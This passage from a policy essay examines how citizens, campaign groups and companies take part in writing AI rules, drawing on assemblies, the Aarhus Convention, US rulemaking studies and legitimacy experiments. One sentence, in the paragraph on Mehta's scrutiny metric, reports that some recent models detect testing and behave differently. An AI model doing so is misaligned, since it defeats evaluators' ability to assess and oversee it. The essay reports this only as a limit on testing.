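According to the same post, assemblies may not suit emergencies, which often need a swift response. Landemore accepts that time may be short, and her first tier is meant to address this. ChatGPT and Meta AI each have about a billion monthly users, so companies could put the same question to a large part of humanity in a week. But this would depend on the companies whose power is in question. She also cites an Economist investigation that compared 25 frontier models with surveys of people in 88 countries and found that the models' values were often more extreme than the average respondent's. A model that summarised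 the world's answers could therefore bias the summary. Landemore proposes having several models debate the draft, with their disagreements recorded, and having people check it in the later tiers. If the process stopped after the first tier, nobody independent would have checked the draft.

She asks technology companies to pay for much of the early work and governments to fund the assemblies, but gives no budget. An assembly that had to ask OpenAI for its second year's budget would find it awkward to recommend that OpenAI slow down. Company money would be less of a problem if it went into a fund that somebody else controlled.

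Landemore models enforcement on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments and campaigners invoke even though no court can enforce it. States and companies that refused to take part could lose access to joint safety research, favourable supplies of chips and diplomatic credibility. She concedes that many countries violate the Declaration daily. The threat over chips is also weakest against American companies, where it matters most, because the United States controls much of the supply and would be very unlikely to cut them off.

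### Procurement and vetoes

*Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes a narrower plan with stronger enforcement. A representative council of 100 randomly selected Americans would train for three months and then serve for two years. The council would choose three constitutions for AI models, and a company would have to offer a model trained on one of them to be eligible for federal contracts.

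The council would choose among constitutions proposed by others. Frontier developers and research organisations could submit them, while a proposal from the public would need 100,000 signatures. Experts in government and industry would prepare the training, and the federal testing centre, now called CAISSI, would analyse the submissions. If White House officials influenced that analysis, the 100 independent citizens could base their choice on biased evidence.

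Some proposals give power to organised groups instead of a random sample. *The Last Vote* (Sahoo and Chhawacharia, 2025) would match participation to risk. Low-risk uses of AI would need only public comments and hearings, and medium-risk uses would go to citizen panels and workshops. For high-risk uses, stakeholder groups would share the decision, with veto rights and a way to appeal. The plan would take at least six years to phase in, and nobody has tested it.

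A veto is far stronger than a recommendation, but its effect depends on what it blocks. A disability organisation could protect its members by vetoing the release of a harmful system, while a developer could keep its old practice by vetoing a safety rule, as on the hypothetical SAFA board. Sahoo and Chhawacharia list industry among seven kinds of contributor, so a law based on their plan would have to specify who could block what. Giving more groups a veto also makes it harder for any proposal to pass. If seven groups each independently approved nine in ten proposals, fewer than half of all proposals would pass.

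Communities with a veto also need representatives, and a lottery avoids the problem of how to choose them. Sahoo and Chhawacharia admit that they have no clear method for identifying legitimate community representatives and few ways to make powerful companies or states comply. If a government chose the representatives, the arrangement would be corporatist in Schmitter's sense, and the veto's independence would depend on theirs.

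### Who controls the question, the evidence and the follow-up

| Design | Question | Evidence | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| East Belgium's assemblies | A council of citizens chosen by lot | Experts invited to the assembly | The regional parliament, which must give reasons |
| Anthropic's constitution, 2023 | Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project | Written instructions from the researchers | Anthropic |
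| OpenAI's grants, 2023 | OpenAI and the teams it chose | Each team | OpenAI |
| Meta's Community Forums | Meta | Material prepared with its research partners | Meta |
| Landemore's three tiers | Companies would run the first tier; the UN would convene the last | AI models first, then human deliberation | Governments and companies, with no legal duty |
| Frazier's council | Fixed in advance: choose three constitutions | CAISSI, with experts from government and industry | Federal agencies, through contracts |
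| Sahoo and Chhawacharia's vetoes | Set by the risk of each use | Seven kinds of contributor | The stakeholder groups, for high-risk uses |

In all the company programmes, the sponsor controlled both the question and the follow-up, and a larger or better-balanced sample would not have changed that. Anthropic, for example, asked how a chatbot should behave but not whether to build a more capable one.

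Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) outlines a way to separate these roles. An expert body with its own money would commission deliberation from existing assemblies, for instance by asking a standing climate assembly about AI's environmental effects. A developer could contribute evidence without choosing the question. Using existing assemblies would also save the time needed to recruit a new group.

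Campaigners are trying to build something similar internationally. *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* (Patel and Wilson, 2025) describes a permanent global assembly that was then being set up, with climate as its first subject. The Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign whose supporters include the Ada Lovelace Institute, calls for citizen deliberation to inform international AI talks. In July 2026 it published recommendations for the next UN Global Dialogue. The Dialogue could hear from an assembly but could not adopt its proposals.

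## What participation needs in order to count, and whether it makes rules more legitimate

The Aarhus Convention makes public participation a right in environmental law. European governments signed it in 1998, and it now binds most of Europe and parts of Central Asia. Article 1 obliges each member state to guarantee access to information, public participation in decisions and access to justice in environmental matters (FCDO, 2005). The Convention does not cover AI models, but it requires much of what participants in AI rule-making have lacked, and more than 20 years of complaints show which requirements governments find hard to meet.

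### What the Aarhus Convention requires

People cannot take part freely if joining a group puts them at risk, so Article 3 forbids governments from penalising, persecuting or harassing anyone for using their rights under the Convention. In 2021 Belarus dissolved Ecohome, an environmental group that had opposed the country's nuclear power station. The other member states voted to suspend Belarus's special rights under the treaty, and Belarus left it the next year. The abuse was exposed through the Convention, but Ecohome could not be restored that way. The other conditions depend on this one, because a group that the state can dissolve is unlikely to sue it.

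Participants also need information while they can still use it. Under Article 4, anyone can ask a public authority for environmental information without giving a reason, and the authority must normally supply it within a month. It may withhold trade secrets, but not information on emissions that matters for protecting the environment. A similar rule for AI could protect a model's design but require the release of reports of harm the model had caused. Today even a government can struggle to get such records. A ChatGPT user killed eight people in British Columbia in February 2026, and the province obtained her chat logs only by suing OpenAI, according to CIVICUS Lens' *Without legal requirements, safeguards depend largely on each company’s policies* (2026). OpenAI says it had given the logs to the federal police in response to a legal request.

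A committee hears complaints that a country has broken the Convention. The EEB, a network of environmental groups, has collected the committee's rulings from 2004 to 2025 (EEB, 2026). In a Lithuanian case about a large landfill, the committee decided that ten working days was too little time for people to study the documents and prepare their response. Participants had the same amount of time, two weeks, to comment on the first draft of the EU Code.

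Article 6 requires participation early, "when all options are open". The committee has dealt with cases in which the public was consulted only after building had started. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about decisions inside AI companies. If a company records an objection only after it has decided, the record shows that someone heard the objection, but not that it could have changed the decision.

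The authority must then take account of what people said and publish its decision with reasons, though it does not have to agree with what they said. Those who think it broke the rules can go to court, and doing so must not be "prohibitively expensive". This limit on costs took years to enforce. Lilian Pallikaropoulos challenged a permit for a cement works in Rugby, England, lost, and faced a bill of about £90,000. Masaryk University's *4th lecture Public Participation* uses her case to show how costs deter appeals. In 2013 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that such costs must not exceed a claimant's means or be objectively unreasonable. England introduced caps that year, starting at £5,000 for an individual.

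The Convention does least about money and staff. Governments must give environmental associations "appropriate" support, with no minimum. The Convention is also weaker on general rules than on individual decisions such as permits. When officials write regulations, Article 8 obliges them only to "strive to promote" participation. Most frontier AI safety rules are general rules, so a country that copied the Convention word for word would give people who object to the release of one model stronger rights than people who object to the testing standard for all models.

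### Who changes a rule when anyone can comment

The United States offers a good test of open participation, because anyone can comment on most draft regulations. Yackee and Yackee (2006), in *A Bias Towards Business?*, analysed almost 1,700 comments on more than 30 rules from 1994 to 2001, comparing what commenters wanted with how each rule changed between its draft and final versions. Businesses had an important influence on the changes, but other commenters did not. Businesses had more influence when they submitted a larger share of the comments.

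According to the Center for Progressive Reform, which favours stronger regulation, the study covered 40 rules from four agencies that dealt with workplace safety, employment standards, railways and highways. Businesses filed 57 per cent of the comments, government bodies 19 per cent and everyone else 22 per cent. The rules drew about 40 comments each on average and were mostly routine regulations that few people had heard of. Many technical standards for AI are likely to be as obscure.

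The study measured the direction of each change, not whether the public was better off, so it does not show that business captured the agencies. A railway company, for example, may persuade officials because it knows how trains brake. A later study, *Rulemaking in the Shade* (Wagner, Barnes and Peters, 2011), found a similar imbalance in the setting of federal limits on toxic air pollution. Regulated firms submitted the vast majority of the detailed comments, dominated the informal meetings with officials, and won the vast majority of the changes, according to The Regulatory Review's *Judicially Enforced Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking Systematically Biases Results in Favor of Regulated Firms*.

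That essay blames the courts as well as the firms. An agency that ignores a detailed objection may lose in court, so officials concentrate on the comments that could support a lawsuit, and regulated firms write most of those. The duty to give reasons and the right to appeal, which Aarhus treats as protections for the public, can therefore increase firms' advantage over the public when only the firms can afford experts and lawyers. An AI law that included both without paying for expert help for the public might help developers most.

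Companies may have more influence over rules partly because they have more at stake, not only because they have more money. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Corporate Lobbying Can Undermine Governance Rulemaking* (2025) reports that companies' comments carried disproportionate weight in SEC rules meant to protect shareholders, who include some very wealthy investment funds. A company's managers have a lot to lose from a single rule, while a fund with shares in thousands of companies has less reason to fight over it.

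Other groups can still influence the rules. The political scientist Maraam Dwidar told the Niskanen Center that coalitions of different kinds of organisation do change federal rules, for instance when a company like Sony works with a civil liberties group. Patients' groups and hospitals that buy AI models could form such a coalition to ask for stricter audits. Sending large numbers of comments is less reliable. Judge-Lord found in *Public Pressure* that mass letter-writing campaigns concentrate on a small share of policies and reflect the partisan leanings of their organisers.

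There is less evidence on AI consultations. *Lost in Translation* (2025) compared consultations in the United States on open-weight models, in Colombia on a national AI roadmap and in Australia on responsible AI. In each country less than 1 per cent of the population took part, and officials showed little sign of responding to what people told them. The apparent lack of response is more serious than the low turnout, because a citizens' assembly also involves far less than 1 per cent of a population and can still change a law if politicians have to respond to it.

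### Whether people accept a rule more readily

Bernauer and Gampfer (2013), in *Effects of civil society involvement on popular legitimacy of global environmental governance*, ran three online experiments on climate negotiations. Gampfer (2013), in *More Democratic Legitimacy through Civil Society Involvement in the UNFCCC Negotiations?*, describes how they worked:

1. Participants chose a five-member national delegation from a list of government agencies and outside organisations. Most picked two or three of each.
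2. One group saw a delegation of officials only. Another saw a delegation that also included an environmental group, a scientific institution and a business association. The two groups gave very similar ratings for how transparent, representative and effective the talks would be, although participants somewhat distrusted the business representatives.
3. Participants rated one of these delegations and then learned that it would change. When they heard that the outside organisations would lose their places, their ratings fell dramatically. When they heard that such organisations would join, their ratings rose substantially.

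Gampfer reports the direction of these effects but gives no figures. The participants were volunteers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, so they were not representative of any population. The third experiment also drew their attention to the change just before asking for new ratings, which probably enlarged the effect. Still, the last two experiments together show that people hardly noticed whether outsiders were present until somebody added or removed them. If the same holds for AI, the European Commission would lose more trust by revising its Code with only the signatories than it would have lost by never inviting 1,000 people.

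The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), which coordinates the system of website addresses, has shared power among the companies, engineers, civil society groups and governments that take part in it. In *Legitimacy in Multistakeholder Global Governance at ICANN*, Jongen and Scholte (2021) interviewed 529 people involved in governing the internet and asked them to rate their confidence in ICANN from 0 (very low) to 4 (very high).

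| Group | People interviewed | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| ICANN staff | 132 | 3.11 |
| ICANN board | 30 | 3.00 |
| Participants in ICANN's policy work | 305 | 2.45 |
| People active in internet governance but not in ICANN | 62 | 2.18 |

Confidence in ICANN was lower among people less involved in it. In a parallel survey of 860 political and social leaders in six countries and in international organisations, about half gave no opinion of ICANN. The rest rated their confidence at an average of 1.7 on a scale from 0 to 3, which put ICANN fifth among 14 global institutions, just ahead of the World Bank and the World Trade Organization. The researchers did not survey the general public because so few people have heard of ICANN.

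These surveys cannot show that taking part in ICANN made people more confident in it. People who already trusted ICANN may have been more willing to join, and those who lost faith in it may have left. A survey of members of a frontier AI process would also miss people who had lost faith and left. The results do show that a multistakeholder body can earn about as much confidence among leaders as government-run bodies, though not much more.

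How well an institution performs also matters. *Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations*, by Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg, reports a survey experiment in four countries in which both procedure and performance affected public confidence. Even a fair process for writing AI rules could therefore lose public confidence if the rules failed.

In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) report the largest recent experiment on who should make AI rules. In December 2025 they showed 14,239 people in seven countries pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing and in war. Each proposal favoured innovation or safety, government or company authority, and national or international rules. People chose proposals that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first (roughly 56 per cent against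 44). Their preferences for government over company authority and for international over national rules were about a quarter as large.

Opinion on company authority also varied by country. People in China, Germany, Britain and the United States preferred government authority, Brazilians slightly preferred self-regulation, and Indians and South Africans had no clear preference. Americans showed no clear preference for international rules. But a separate US survey in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) found that people preferred multinational bodies and public-private partnerships, even though they thought American dominance in AI was very important. The difference may come from the questions, because the cross-country experiment made people choose between whole packages of rules.

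Neither study tested whether people trust an AI rule more when civil society helps to write it. *Which Agency to Regulate AI?*, by Rozas and Pérez-Durán, comes closer by asking 1,200 people in Spain to judge hypothetical EU agencies whose boards and ethics committees gave different roles to member states and stakeholder groups. The conference abstract describes the design but gives no results, so the best evidence on this question still comes from climate policy and the internet.

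### Acceptance and what deserves it

All these surveys measure what people believe. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) uses legitimacy in that sense and argues that good performance alone cannot secure it. People also want rules to come from institutions they recognise, with reasons they can follow and a way to challenge decisions. But people can also accept an arrangement that treats them badly, and this problem gets less attention. The railway lawyer Richard Olney expected the federal railway commission to be such an arrangement.

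ICANN is a milder example. A later study, *Inequality and legitimacy in global governance* (Jongen and Scholte, 2022), found no link between how much inequality participants saw at ICANN and how legitimate they thought it was. Participants mostly judged its legitimacy on other grounds. That may be reasonable for people who care most about a working internet, but it means high confidence in ICANN is not evidence of equal influence.

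In a 1990 laboratory experiment, the psychologists Lind, Kanfer and Earley set students a work target. Some students could comment before the experimenters decided on it, some only afterwards, and some not at all. Those who commented beforehand thought the procedure fairest, but those who commented too late to change anything still thought it fairer than those who had no say. An organiser could therefore gain some acceptance from a consultation that cannot affect the outcome. To judge whether a rule deserves acceptance, someone has to check whether the process gave participants information in time, left the decision open to change, and allowed those who lost to appeal.

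### Remedies and their record

Paying people to take part is the most direct way to correct unequal resources. California has done this for decades in regulating electricity and gas companies. A consumer group that can show it made a substantial contribution to a decision by the state's utilities commission can claim back the cost of its lawyers and experts, and the companies' customers ultimately pay. But the money comes afterwards, often late, which favours established organisations that can afford to wait. A scheme for AI could charge developers a fee and pay small groups part of their costs in advance. In July, the Citizens' Track campaign asked for more funding for democratic AI projects, according to MLex's *AI rules need public input to avoid legitimacy crisis* (2026).

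Since 2012, ICANN has spent a substantial amount to bring in people from under-represented regions. Jongen and Scholte found that participants from poorer regions had slightly more confidence in ICANN than those from richer ones. Among leaders outside ICANN, those in the Philippines and South Africa had the least confidence in it, at about 1.3 out of 3. Jongen and Scholte suggest that the funding may explain the difference. The funding may also have made recipients reluctant to criticise ICANN because it paid for their travel, so it is safer to give the money to an independent fund.

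Reserved seats help when they come with resources. The EU already pays organisations that represent consumers, workers, environmental interests and small businesses to take part in writing European standards. They can argue for changes but have no vote in the main standards bodies. If the Commission requests a standard for general-purpose AI models, these groups will have a means of influence that the Code's participants lacked. US law requires federal advisory committees to represent a fair balance of views and generally to meet in public. The law does not cover a private phone call between a chief executive and the president, and the government can close a discretionary committee at any time.

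Publishing a list of meetings makes influence visible but does not equalise it. OIRA, the White House office that reviews draft US regulations, lists its meetings with outside groups. According to the Center for Progressive Reform's *New Research Affirms that Corporate Interest Lobbying at OIRA Holds Sway*, Haeder and Yackee used these records to show that more lobbying was associated with larger changes to the rules, and that the process tended to favour business lobbyists. Nobody could have measured this without the list. The same research cannot be done on the EU Code because the minutes of the developers' workshops in Brussels are missing.

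Conflict-of-interest rules work best when the public can also see what the advisers concluded. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) screens its outside advisers for financial conflicts and usually takes their votes in public. In November 2020, none of the 11 advisers who considered the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab accepted a key trial as primary evidence that it worked. The FDA approved the drug the following June, and three advisers resigned. The agency could overrule its independent advisers, but it had to explain why. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes expert groups, so far untried, that would respond to reports of dangerous AI models. Engineers from the AI laboratories could serve on these groups but would have to step aside in some cases.

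A cooling-off period bars officials from lobbying their former colleagues for a fixed time after they leave. The case for it is based partly on Dwidar and Thomas (2024), who use about 2,000 comments on federal rules to argue that interest groups do exceptionally well when they hire former agency officials as lobbyists. But former officials can still coach other lobbyists during this period. A long ban on taking industry jobs would be harder to evade, but it could put off the engineers whom a government testing centre most needs to recruit.

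Government technical staff can check a developer's claims directly if they have enough access. Mehta proposes measuring the scrutiny a model has received by multiplying each evaluator's hours by a weight for independence and a weight for access, then adding up the results. Mehta's placeholder weights for access are 1 for full access to the model and 0.2 for use through an ordinary public interface. In an invented example, a developer's own team with an independence weight of 0.3 spends 1,000 hours with full access and scores 300. A fully independent government team that spends 500 hours with only public access scores 100, but with full access it would score 500. A promise of government testing therefore means little without the terms of access. Even full access has limits, because some recent models detect that they are being tested and behave differently.

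### What legitimacy scores leave out

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) rates six AI governance arrangements, including the EU AI Act, Britain's testing institute and the voluntary commitments of frontier laboratories. Each receives one of four grades, from strong to failing, on legitimacy, accountability and four other qualities. The legitimacy grade depends on whether an arrangement gives public reasons that the people under it could reasonably accept. The FDA's regulation of AI medical devices receives "adequate", and the use of algorithms in criminal sentencing receives "strained". Legitimacy and people's ability to contest decisions were under strain more consistently than the ability to correct a system.

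Rost made all 36 judgements alone and asks other researchers to repeat them. A larger gap is that the legitimacy question covers the reasons given for a decision, not who took part in making it. A committee of developers could therefore score better than an open assembly by explaining its decisions better. The question about contesting decisions partly corrects for this, but people can contest a rule only once it exists. Rost also left out China because he could not read its regulations in the original, so the scores do not cover participation under a one-party state.

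*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) compares the official AI policies of seven countries and the EU. The researchers link every score to a particular provision, so their judgements are easy to check. They say they assess what a policy provides on paper, not whether anyone enforces it. A right of appeal could therefore score much the same whether it costs a citizen £90,000 or nothing to use.

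Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest a better indicator for companies, the number of decisions that changed after somebody challenged them. Rule-makers could publish the same figure for each type of participant, along with each change requested and the reason for accepting or refusing it. Publishing this for the EU Code would have made it much clearer whether Google's and Microsoft's objections moved discrimination off the mandatory list. Organisers could still manipulate the count by putting weak clauses in a draft to give up later, or by counting punctuation corrections as concessions, so somebody independent would have to judge which changes mattered.

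### Delay, representation and borrowed credit

Wide participation takes time, and a dangerous model may require a rule sooner. This is a strong objection in an emergency, but not for a rule that takes effect months later. US agencies can already skip advance comment when they have good cause, issue a rule at once and take comments afterwards. An AI regulator could do the same and let the emergency rule expire unless it had answered the comments by a fixed date. Participants can also agree on some emergency measures beforehand. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of stock exchanges, which halt trading when prices move past a level the exchanges set in advance.

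Critics also ask whom campaign groups represent. Bernauer and Betzold (2012), in *Civil society in global environmental governance*, accept that many such groups lack democratic legitimacy because the public did not elect them. This does not matter when a laboratory reports a flaw in a safety test, since the number of members it has does not affect whether it is right. But a group that claims to know how much risk the public will accept needs to be representative. Rule-makers can ask such a group to disclose its members and funding, and can check its claim against a survey or a citizens' assembly. They should ask the same of trade associations.

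The last objection is that taking part gives credibility to a decision that officials have already made. The evidence mostly supports it. In Bernauer and Gampfer's third experiment, ratings rose as soon as people heard that outside groups would join, before those groups had done anything, and the students in the 1990 study gave some credit even for a hearing that came too late. Groups can protect themselves by setting conditions before they accept an invitation, such as the right to publish their objections next to the final text. They can also leave. The climate experiments suggest that losing participants harms the organiser, but those participants were pushed out rather than choosing to leave. Reporters Without Borders walked out of the drafting of the EU Code, but nobody appears to have measured whether this changed opinions of the result.
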